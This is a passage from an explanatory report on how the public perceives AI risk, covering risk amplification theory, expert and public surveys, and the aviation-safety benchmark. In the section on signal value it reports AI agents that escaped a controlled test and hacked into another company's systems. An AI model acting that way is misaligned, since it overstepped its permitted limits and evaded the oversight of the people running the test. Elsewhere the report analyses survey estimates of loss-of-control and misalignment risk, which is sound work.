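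In the second stage, people and institutions respond, and their responses have further effects. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including French-made versions, fell by over 25%. The process can also weaken concern. Kasperson and colleagues cite indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that the public largely ignores.

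How people respond to an accident depends partly on its *signal value*, meaning how much they think it reveals about future accidents. A train wreck can kill many people without causing widespread alarm, because people think they understand railways. Three Mile Island alarmed people around the world, though it killed no one at the time. Slovic's students also saw small accidents as a stronger warning when the hazard seemed unknown. So a technology's novelty can make its accidents more frightening even if it adds little to everyday fear.

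A weakness of the framework is that it can explain almost any reaction afterwards, because it includes so many influences and some of them can work in either direction. Kasperson and colleagues themselves called it "fledgling" and said it needed empirical tests.

### The AI agents that left a test

One incident in 2026 seems to have had high signal value. According to Reuters, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company knew at first. Reuters mentioned no deaths or injuries, so by the usual measures of harm this was a small accident.

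Kasperson and colleagues list events that may have high signal value and the conclusions people may draw from them. For example, when waste spreads beyond a hazardous site, people may conclude that the managers are not in control. OpenAI's agents similarly escaped from a place meant to contain them. The list also includes officials resigning for reasons of conscience, which may suggest that managers are hiding the risks. A researcher left Anthropic over the dangers of AI in September, so two of the listed kinds of events made the news within a few months.

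By late September, 73% of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the escape changed anyone's mind, because the companies had also been calling for slower development and 69% of respondents had followed that news.

Researchers could test this explanation more directly by telling some participants that AI agents had left a test and broken into a company, and telling others that human hackers had used AI to do the same damage. If signal value matters, the first group should take the incident as a stronger warning of worse accidents and become more worried about AI. If both groups react alike, people are probably responding to the break-in itself.

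Polls could also provide evidence against this explanation. If it is right, worry about losing control of AI should have risen more than worry about jobs, because the incident revealed little about whether AI will replace workers. If both rose equally, a general change of mood would be a more likely cause. And if the incident was frightening because AI is poorly understood, people who feel they understand AI should have reacted less. An equally strong reaction among heavy users, who presumably find AI more familiar, would suggest that the alarm did not come from unfamiliarity.

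## Is public worry about AI out of line with expert estimates?

Americans' worry about AI has not fallen as more of them use it. Whether that is a problem depends on whether the worry is justified. One classic standard for judging this compares people's fears with the harm they can expect. The other also allows for things people reasonably care about besides the number of deaths.

### The case for counting expected harm

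Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A hazard that is certain to kill 100 people has the same expected harm as one with a 1% chance of killing 10,000. By this standard, people who fear the first hazard much less than the second are making a mistake.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a version of this view. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), his review of Slovic's collected papers, begins with a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in the late 1980s. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, radiation from nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the agency's experts rated as a high concern. The public worried least about indoor air pollution and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, but the experts rated both as high concerns. The agency noted that its policies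 and budget seemed to follow the public's priorities.

The best argument for Sunstein's position is that safety budgets are limited. Suppose an agency could use the same money to prevent either ten deaths from radon or one from buried waste. If the agency cleans up the waste because voters fear it more, nine more people die. Most of those voters would probably choose differently if they knew the numbers.

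Sunstein also explains that people get the numbers wrong because they judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. For instance, people rush to insure their homes after an earthquake, then gradually stop as the memory fades. Sunstein accepts that this shortcut can be sensible for someone with little information, but argues that it leads to serious errors and that governments should usually follow the evidence instead.

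### What a death count leaves out

Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments tend to omit. People care whether those exposed to a risk chose it, whether they also get the benefits, and whether it could kill many people at once.

Suppose skiing kills 100 people in a region every decade, and a dam above a town of 10,000 has a 1% chance per decade of bursting and killing everyone there. Both hazards have an expected toll of 100 deaths per decade. But the skiers chose their risk and enjoy the sport, while nobody asked the townspeople, and the dam's electricity goes to a city elsewhere. A flood would also kill whole families and leave no community to rebuild the town. Someone who would rather spend money on the dam is making a value judgement, not an arithmetical error. An official who treats the two hazards as equal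 is also making a value judgement, and technical training gives the official no special authority to make it.

This argument justifies only some public fears, because caring more about catastrophes doesn't excuse a false belief about how likely they are. People also disagree about values. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticised Sunstein for overlooking the cultural conflicts behind disputes about risk. But they acknowledged that the best defence of his programme might be that leaving decisions to experts could keep those conflicts out of the law.

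Sunstein's approach also depends on the experts being right, as a review of his later book *Risk and Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) had already discussed biases in the judgements of both experts and lay people.

The two standards can be partly combined. The likelihood of a disaster and the number of people it would kill are factual questions, so evidence should settle them where it exists. How much worse it is to die in a catastrophe, or from a risk one never accepted, is a question of values. Dread is excessive if it depends on a probability that the evidence contradicts, but not simply because people give catastrophes extra weight.

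### Why AI is harder to judge than nuclear power

Researchers could compare public fears of nuclear power with technical estimates of its risk. Engineers could model accidents using estimates of how often pumps and valves fail, and doctors had data on deaths from radiation. The models could be badly wrong, as the dispute over the Reactor Safety Study's margins of error showed, but critics could check the assumptions and argue about specific numbers.

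Records exist for some AI harms, such as fraud and car crashes. But AI has never caused a catastrophe that killed a million people, so there is no past rate to extrapolate from. Nobody can calculate the probability of such a catastrophe from the failure rates of an AI system's parts either, because the danger depends on what future systems will be able to do and how people will use them. Experts can draw on theory, laboratory tests and smaller incidents, but they have to use judgement to turn this evidence into a probability.

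We therefore learn less from comparing the public with experts on AI than we did on nuclear power. The experts' estimate of AI risk is also an opinion, and it may depend on which experts researchers ask. Still, experts know more about the technology, so if the two groups disagree, the public may well be wrong.

### AI researchers see less risk and more benefit

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared the 1,100 Germans from their earlier study with 119 academic AI experts. Both groups rated the same 71 scenarios, again on a scale from −100 to +100.

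| Average over 71 scenarios | German public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12.7 | +25.2 |
| Personal risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The researchers considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, but their average rating for overall value was still slightly negative.

Brauner and colleagues also calculated how heavily risk and benefit weighed in people's overall view of AI. Among members of the public who saw the same benefit, those whose average risk rating was ten points higher rated AI's value about 3.6 points lower. Among researchers, the difference was about two points. A benefit rating ten points higher went with a value rating about seven points higher for the public and six for researchers. The public therefore gave risk about half the weight of benefit (0.361 against 0.703),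 and researchers about a third (0.195 against 0.623).

In a second analysis in the same paper, Brauner and colleagues compared scenarios instead of people and found that risk had almost the same weight for researchers (−0.483) as for the public (−0.504). Both groups marked down the riskier uses of AI by similar amounts, which makes it doubtful that AI researchers dismiss risks. The two groups' weights differ mainly when the comparison is between people who see AI in general as more or less risky.

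Some of the gap in perceived risk may have nothing to do with knowledge of AI. The researchers had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of the researchers were men. The comparison did not adjust for age or gender. Participants also rated the risk to themselves personally, and their circumstances differ. The public gave "AI threatens my professional future" a risk rating of +15.1, and the researchers gave it −13.3. Both ratings could be right if AI researchers have better career prospects than most people.

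### A survey of 272 experts on catastrophic risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, gives a very different picture. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and the three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

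For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI safeguards, and once for a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The table shows the average chances for six of the risks.

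| Risk | Business as usual | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition to develop AI quickly | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The top two categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to cause harm, while the broader "dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

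An outcome counted as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, the collapse of infrastructure across several countries, the global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy, so a catastrophe did not have to kill anyone. These outcomes are not equally bad. Treating a million deaths as equal to $100 billion, for example, would value each life at only $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that some experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after learning that some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

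The results therefore don't mean that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks. They also don't show how likely at least one catastrophe is. If each of 18 risks had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10% if a single event would set off all of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and think the risks are probably correlated.

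### How AI can seem both safe and potentially catastrophic

The academics in the German-led study saw AI as less risky than the public did, while the experts in the Delphi survey saw substantial chances of catastrophe. These results are compatible, since the same expert could hold both views.

One reason is that the German-led study averaged risk ratings over many uses of AI. Someone can think AI will be good at diagnosing illness and harmless as company for elderly people, and still worry about its use in weapons. The first two judgements lower the person's average rating without reducing the danger from weapons.

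A catastrophe can also be unlikely and still worth worrying about. The academics rated AI destroying humanity within ten years at −76.0 on likelihood, between the lowest two of the six answers. A person who thought the chance was 10% could reasonably have picked either of those answers, because they would still expect it not to happen. Yet a 10% chance of a million deaths over five years equals 100,000 expected deaths, or 20,000 a year.

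The surveys also covered different outcomes. Human extinction is far more extreme than a $100 billion loss, so an expert could think extinction almost impossible and a very expensive cyberattack fairly likely. Participants in the German-led study rated the risk to themselves, while those in the Delphi survey assessed harm to the world. An expert could expect to do well personally even if AI caused a disaster somewhere else.

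### Which experts, and how much do they agree?

The two studies also defined "expert" differently. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 AI researchers, including people in their own networks, and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Participants needed at least basic knowledge of AI and more than a year's experience in the field. Of the 119 who qualified, 77 were from Germany, and only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. Half had published five papers or fewer.

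Participants in the Delphi survey needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Many therefore worked on AI's dangers, and only nine reported working for a leading AI company. The team invited 826 people, either directly or after colleagues nominated them, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form.

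Both methods of selecting experts could have affected the results. People who build AI may be optimistic about it, and may have chosen the field for that reason. People who study AI risks, especially those who volunteer for a survey about them, are probably more worried than other experts. In the Delphi survey, participants also estimated only the risks they said they knew about, so each estimate came from people who may have been particularly concerned about that risk. Some groups were small, with just 34 people claiming expertise in environmental harm.

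The averages also hide sharp disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over how likely catastrophes are, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. In such cases, an average can be a poor guide to what most experts think. If four experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and a fifth put it at 85%, their average would be 21%, which is not close to anyone's estimate.

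Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one tournament counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people. For a disaster of that size, a 0.01% chance means 80,000 expected deaths and a 0.35% chance means 2.8 million. Even the lower figure is not trivial, so fear of an AI catastrophe is not necessarily irrational by Sunstein's standard. But the higher figure is 35 times as large, and there is no accident record to check them against.

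This uncertainty makes it hard to use the Delphi results as a safety standard. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey team argues that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That may be true of a measured 10% chance, but the team's paper describes the percentages as summaries of belief rather than reliable real-world frequencies, and warns that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The results are good evidence that many specialists are seriously worried, but weaker evidence that any particular risk is above or below an acceptable level.

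The experts' worries did not simply follow their estimates of harm, either. When all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked only 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have come to mind more easily, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about. Sunstein and Slovic gave much the same explanations for the public's fears.

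### Where public worry exceeds, matches or falls short of expert judgement

The 71 scenarios allow the most direct comparison for specific worries.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: researchers | Personal risk: public | Personal risk: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flies airplanes autonomously | +25.2 | +44.9 | +37.0 | −13.0 |
| drives cars independently | +68.9 | +60.2 | +36.1 | −11.1 |
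| decides on medical treatments | +29.7 | +47.4 | +45.9 | +12.8 |
| escapes human control | +18.1 | −24.2 | +57.2 | +43.9 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | +42.3 | +30.7 |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | +56.5 | +48.7 | +46.4 |
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 | +68.4 | +77.8 |
| independently writes news | +55.5 | +81.0 | +50.3 | +70.2 |
| favours certain groups of people | +13.0 | +66.7 | +38.2 | +62.3 |

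Only about 25 researchers rated each scenario, so differences of less than roughly 25 points could easily be due to chance.

The public's worry clearly exceeds the researchers' for AI that flies planes, drives cars or decides on medical treatments. The researchers rated self-driving cars and self-flying planes as slightly safer than neutral, but the public considered both fairly risky. Evidence could best settle these disagreements, because researchers can count crashes and compare patients' results. The public might still object to handing such decisions to a machine after seeing good safety data, but that would be a disagreement about values.

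The two groups gave similar ratings to the risk of job losses and to the risk of criminal misuse. If anything, the researchers were more convinced that criminals would misuse AI. The Delphi survey also supports taking misuse seriously, since 26.8% of its experts chose weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, more than chose any other. Someone who worries about job losses and misuse is in line with experts in both studies, though the Delphi experts ranked unemployment and inequality below weapons.

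The public seems to worry too little about bias, at least by the researchers' standards. The researchers were far more likely to expect AI to favour some groups of people, and they rated that risk 24 points higher than the public did. They rated the risk of AI-written news 20 points higher. Neither difference in risk is conclusive on its own, but the Delphi experts also put false information among the five most severe risks.

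Loss of control is the hardest worry to classify. The public rated it 42 points more likely than the AI researchers did, and rated the destruction of humanity 56 points more likely. By this comparison, the public's expectations are too high. But the researchers still rated loss of control as a serious personal risk if it happened, only 13 points below the public's rating. The Delphi experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, close to their figure for weapons and cyberattacks. Their definition of a catastrophe was too broad for this estimate to confirm the public's fears of extinction, but it shows that many specialists take misalignment about as seriously as misuse.

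It would be wrong to tell people either that experts consider fear of losing control of AI irrational or that experts expect it to happen. Most of the academics didn't expect it, and the Delphi average implies about a 17% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030.

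## How safe do people say AI should be, compared with aircraft?

To say how safe AI needs to be, somebody has to decide on an *acceptable risk*, the level of risk people say they would tolerate from an activity, given its benefits. Estimates of AI's risk can't settle that. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff calls it perhaps the most widely sought quantity in managing hazardous technologies, because a technology below that level would need no further worry. In a 2025 survey, nearly all Australians wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The researcher who published the result said AI was at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation.

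### From tolerated risks to "times safer"

If Starr's 1,000-fold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks holds for AI, people would probably demand far more safety from a system that could harm everybody than from a chatbot they choose to open. But Starr's method needs a long accident record, and there isn't one for AI catastrophes. It also assumes that people approve of any risk they have put up with.

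The 1978 team instead asked people how many times safer or riskier each hazard should be, or whether its present risk was acceptable. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable when extra safety would no longer be worth its cost.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated this question in 2013. They counted "presently acceptable" as 1 and "could be twice as risky" as one half, then took the geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large answers. A result above 1 means people wanted the hazard to be safer. The two columns show results for people who had first judged the hazards' risks and for those who had first judged their benefits.

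| How many times safer it should be | Risk group | Benefit group |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| X-rays | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Handguns | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Skiing | 12.1 | 7.1 |

Participants thought airlines were already slightly safer than they needed to be, even so soon after the San Francisco crash. Requiring AI to be as safe as aviation would therefore probably set a standard that most people consider more than good enough.

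The result for skiing is the opposite of what Starr would have predicted. Participants considered it the most voluntary of the thirty hazards but wanted it to be about 7 to 12 times safer. These figures are hard to take literally, because if half of the risk group had found skiing acceptable, the other half would have had to ask for it to be about 146 times safer to produce a geometric mean of 12.1. Participants also agreed less about how much safer the hazards should be (0.21 in one group and 0.28 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1) than about perceived risk (0.37).

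In 1978, people wanted larger improvements for the hazards they considered riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. By 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. On average, participants rated handguns the riskiest of the thirty hazards but wanted almost no change. Ratings of how risky AI seems therefore can't show how much safer people want it to be.

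### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Self-driving cars are the kind of AI that most resembles an ordinary product. Researchers can count the deaths these cars cause and compare them with the deaths human drivers cause.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin. The researchers described traffic risks of different sizes, as deaths per kilometre driven or per head of population, rather than asking how many times safer self-driving cars should be. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), participants could answer "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". Some judged human-driven cars and others self-driving ones.

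For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the share of people who accepted a risk changed with its size. They then compared the death rates at which the two kinds were equally acceptable, and found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, puts the global rate at 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people a year and says people would accept about three to five from self-driving cars.

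People would tolerate a risk four times lower than today's traffic risk, but half of the participants hoped for one about 100 times lower, roughly the level of trains and airliners. So even for a product with a clear safety record, the answer depends on whether researchers ask what people will tolerate or what they would be comfortable with.

A strict standard can also lead to more deaths. If a government bans self-driving cars that are only twice as safe as human drivers, people will die in crashes those cars would have prevented. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their results "not conclusive" because they came from a single survey, and said they hoped to repeat it in more countries.

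### The 2025 Queensland survey

Advanced AI has no human driver to serve as a benchmark, so the University of Queensland used commercial aviation in its 2025 survey of 933 people (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). In the university's 2024 survey, Australians ranked AI third among likely causes of human extinction.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety standard for AI | 94% expect it to match or exceed commercial aviation's |
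| Technology companies | 23% trust them to ensure AI safety |
| Pace of regulation | 83% think it already lags behind the technology |
| Bigger worry about government | 74% too little regulation, 26% too much |
| Government's priority | 72% chose managing risks over driving innovation |
| Ten-year delay to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| Fifty-year delay | A majority would support it |
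| 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would refuse |

When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% of respondents cited privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it. About nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection would increase their trust.

If the sample was as good as a random one, the margin of error is only about 1.5 points for the 94% and three points for the half who refused the 1% risk. The wording of the questions matters more than this margin, but Noetel's article doesn't include the questions or describe how the team recruited participants. "Expect" could mean that people predict AI will be this safe or that they demand it. They probably demand it, since they have so little trust in AI companies. The University of Queensland's *New research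 reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a technical report from 26 November 2025 as the basis for these figures.

### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners (large Boeing airliners) crashing every day. If each carried about 330 people, roughly 600,000 people would die each year, about 4,000 times as many as the roughly 150 he says die each year in commercial aviation.

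The 600,000 is harder to trace. Noetel says that forecasters with proven records in prediction tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%, but he doesn't show how he converted this into yearly deaths. If a catastrophe kills all 8 billion people, a 2% chance means 160 million expected deaths, or 2.1 million a year over 75 years, about 14,000 times aviation's toll. If it kills only a tenth of the population, the result is about 1,400 times aviation's toll, and neither result matches the 600,000.

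The 2% and 12% figures match results from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, gave median chances of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction through AI. The AI specialists' medians were 12% and 3%. The table combines the two outcomes by counting everyone as dying in an extinction and exactly a tenth of humanity in any smaller catastrophe.

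| | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Chance of a smaller catastrophe | 1.75% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from a smaller catastrophe | 14 million | 72 million |
| Total expected deaths by 2100 | 44.4 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year, over 75 years | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
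| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | 3,947 | 27,733 |

These round to Noetel's two headline figures, 4,000 for the forecasters and 30,000 for the AI experts. The team may have used another method, but then it would be quite a coincidence that both figures match.

### Changing the assumptions

The aviation figure looks too low. Noetel gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, which fits 150 deaths a year if passengers make 4.5 billion journeys. But Fortune (2025) reports a study that found one death per 13.7 million boardings from 2018 to 2022, or about 330 deaths a year for the same number of journeys. Airways' *Commercial airliners* reports that the Flight Safety Foundation (2026) counted more than 400 deaths among passengers and crew in 2025. With 330 to 400 deaths a year, the multiple falls from 4,000 to between 1,500 and 1,800.

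Spreading the risk evenly over 75 years matters more. Noetel says that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but a forecast for 2100 doesn't show how much of the danger exists now. Forecasters may expect most of it to come from much more capable systems decades away. For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, the lowest forecast for 2030 that Saeri and colleagues cite works out at 16,000 expected deaths a year. That is about 100 times aviation's 150 deaths, rather than 4,000 times, while the highest forecast for 2030 gives about 3,700 times.

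The forecasts are the weakest part, because the tournament took place before ChatGPT's release and nobody has a proven record of predicting events 75 years ahead. Experts also disagree about whether to worry at all. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers whose answers suggest that most are not concerned about an existential threat. But Noetel cites estimates of up to 25% from AI researchers and company heads.

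The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of aviation as the benchmark. The estimate of 600,000 deaths a year from AI is about 4,000 times too high by the aviation standard. Divided among 8 billion people, it is 7.5 deaths per 100,000, which is less than half the global rate of road deaths in the self-driving car study and about twice what its participants would tolerate from self-driving cars.

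Still, none of these changes brings AI close to aviation's safety. Over 75 years, 150 deaths a year add up to 11,250. For AI's expected toll to be that low, the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by 2100 would have to be about 1 in 71,000. Very few forecasts are that low, so Noetel is probably right that most forecasters see far more risk than an aviation standard would allow, though the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 4,000.

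### What an average hides

Five plane crashes a day would kill people steadily, while the forecasts concern a disaster that will probably never happen. The superforecasters estimate a 97.87% chance that no AI catastrophe of this size occurs by 2100, in which case there would be no deaths from one in any year. If one does occur, it would kill at least 800 million people. A steady 600,000 deaths a year is therefore unlikely in either case.

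Two very different hazards can have this same expected toll. One kills 600,000 people every year. The other has a 1% chance each year of killing 60 million and otherwise does no harm. Over 75 years, the first kills 45 million people for certain. The second has a 47% chance of killing nobody (0.99⁷⁵) and a 53% chance of killing at least 60 million.

People would deal with these hazards very differently. If five Dreamliners crashed in a day, regulators would ground the model within hours, and engineers would have five wrecks to study. The second hazard has far greater catastrophic potential, because it might look safe for decades and then kill 100 times as many people in one disaster as the first kills in a year. Noetel's image makes the forecasts easier to picture, but it replaces a rare disaster with a frequent one.

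The psychologists who founded the field met the same problem with nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of the worst accident it considered, with 3,300 prompt deaths, at about 1 in 2 million per year. That averages less than one death every 600 years, which would worry few people. In *Rating the Risks*, lay people's estimates of deaths in average and disastrous years, and their ratings of dread and of how likely an accident was to be fatal, predicted their risk ratings almost perfectly. Average deaths alone would have missed part of what people were judging.

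Averaging also gives the least certain forecast the most weight. In the reconstruction above, extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths (30.4 million of 44.4 million), although they gave it only a 0.38% chance. If they had said 0.1%, the multiple would have been about 2,200 instead of 4,000. It is very hard to tell from evidence which probability is closer to the truth.

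### What would "as safe as aviation" mean?

Few people know how safe flying is, and the survey's participants may have thought it more dangerous than it is. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave flying a risk score of 34 and cycling a score of 20. Someone with that impression could ask for AI to be as safe as flying without having in mind a chance of death close to 1 in 30 million.

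Even a person who knew that number would have trouble applying it to AI, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. It might be a single conversation with a chatbot. If a billion people each had one conversation a day, a 1-in-30-million risk would allow about 12,000 deaths a year, 80 times aviation's toll. If AI had to match aviation's yearly deaths instead, the limit would be 150. A third possibility is that people weren't thinking of a number at all, and wanted AI to have what aviation has, such as compulsory tests and accident investigators. The strong support for testing and audits in the same survey makes this quite plausible. (Whether aviation is a good model for AI is a separate question.)

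Specialists haven't agreed on a number either. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk in aviation, nuclear energy, food and medicines. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate for these systems.

The question is also easy to agree with. As Noetel reports it, it mentions no downside to greater safety, and few people would say that AI should be more dangerous than a plane. The survey would have been more informative if it had offered other benchmarks, such as cars or medicines, or had told people what they might give up for greater safety.

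Answers about AI policy change with the options offered. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a poll of 2,010 people by a group that wants stronger rules. Most people chose a "balanced" approach when it was offered, and 69% chose strict rules once it was removed. The Queensland result on regulation, 74% to 26%, came from a similar forced choice, so it may include many people who would have preferred something in between.

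Two other Australian polls show how far results can differ. In the campaign's poll, published in February 2026, 46% said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In March, the Lowy Institute, a think tank, found 64%, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have moved 18 points in about a month, so differences in the questions or samples probably account for most of the gap. Concern does seem to be rising, though, because when Lowy repeated its question, the figure rose from 52% in 2024 to 65% by November 2026.

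### When safety has a price

The questions about delay and benefits are more informative than the one about aviation because people had to give something up. Their answers suggest that the 94% were not setting a numerical limit.

Since 94% wanted aviation's standard and 80% supported the ten-year delay, at least 74% did both. The delay would still leave a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, that risk would equal about 53,000 expected deaths a year over 75 years, more than 350 times aviation's toll. People can consistently hold both views, because they can prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk without finding 0.5% acceptable. Answers to the 1% question are harder to reconcile with an aviation standard. Half of the participants refused that risk even with the large benefits. If the other half accepted it, at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as aviation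 but would take a risk hundreds of times greater for a large enough reward.

Supporting the delay makes sense even if you count only expected deaths. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, cutting its risk by 4.5 percentage points would prevent 36 million expected deaths. The ten-year delay would be worthwhile unless advanced AI could have saved an average of more than 3.6 million lives a year during that time. Some people think it could, by speeding up medical research. The question also assumes that a delay would make AI ten times safer. Many people who accept that in a survey might doubt it in practice, for instance because other countries could keep developing AI.

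Half of the participants refused the 1% risk, which is harder to explain by counting expected harm. Giving 8 billion people 20 more years each would add 160 billion years of life. If the catastrophe killed everybody and people had 40 years left on average, a 1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 3.2 billion years, a fiftieth as much.

They may have been thinking of future generations, whom this calculation leaves out, or felt that nobody has the right to risk everyone's life. Others may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits. Researchers could separate these reasons by asking people whether they would accept the same benefits at a 1% risk of death if only volunteers faced that risk. If most people accepted, their objection would be to imposing the risk on others, much as Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks would suggest. If they still refused,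 they probably doubted the benefits or thought a 1% chance of death was too high for anyone.

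## Do comparisons with familiar hazards change how risky something seems?

Noetel's reference to five Dreamliners a day is a *risk comparison*, a message that explains one hazard by comparing it with another, usually a more familiar one. His comparison makes AI sound more dangerous. Most research on risk comparisons began with the opposite case, a company trying to convince its neighbours that a hazard is small.

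### Five ranks of comparison

Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988) wrote *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for chemical plant managers on how to explain their plants' emissions to people living nearby. The chemical industry's American trade association published it. The chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts risk comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable the public is likely to find them.

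| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two times, or with a legal standard | The risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed scrubbers |
| 2 | Two solutions to the same problem, or the same risk in two places | Burning the waste or burying it |
| 3 | Average and peak risk, or one source of a harm and all its sources | The plant's share of all lung cancer in the town |
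| 4 | Risk and cost, or two specific causes of one disease | The emissions cause less lung cancer than natural radon |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | The emissions are less dangerous than driving to this meeting |

People choose to drive, know the danger and feel in control, but none of this is true of factory fumes. A manager who compares the two also seems to argue that anyone who drives has given up the right to object to the fumes. According to the manual, such a comparison is "almost guaranteed to provoke outrage" unless the audience already trusts the speaker.

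Under this scheme, the claim that AI is safer than flying would fall in the fifth rank. The claim that AI should be as safe as flying is closer to a first-rank comparison with a standard, though the standard was written for a different hazard.

The manual's writers based the ranking on their experience and had not tested it. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups to judge the acceptability of 14 example statements from the manual, and found no correlation between these judgements and the manual's predictions. With only 14 statements, a weak relationship would have been hard to detect, but the manual had predicted a strong one.

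Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had helped write the manual, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They found it particularly surprising that people had rated comparisons of unrelated risks fairly favourably. They pointed out that participants had imagined a calm meeting, and expected such comparisons to do worse with an angry audience. The sample statement was also modest, because it said that its only purpose was to put the risk in context and didn't tell people to accept the risk.

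Sandman later conceded in a note on the manual that research "hasn't borne out all its seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by the warning about the worst comparisons.

### An imaginary asbestos trial

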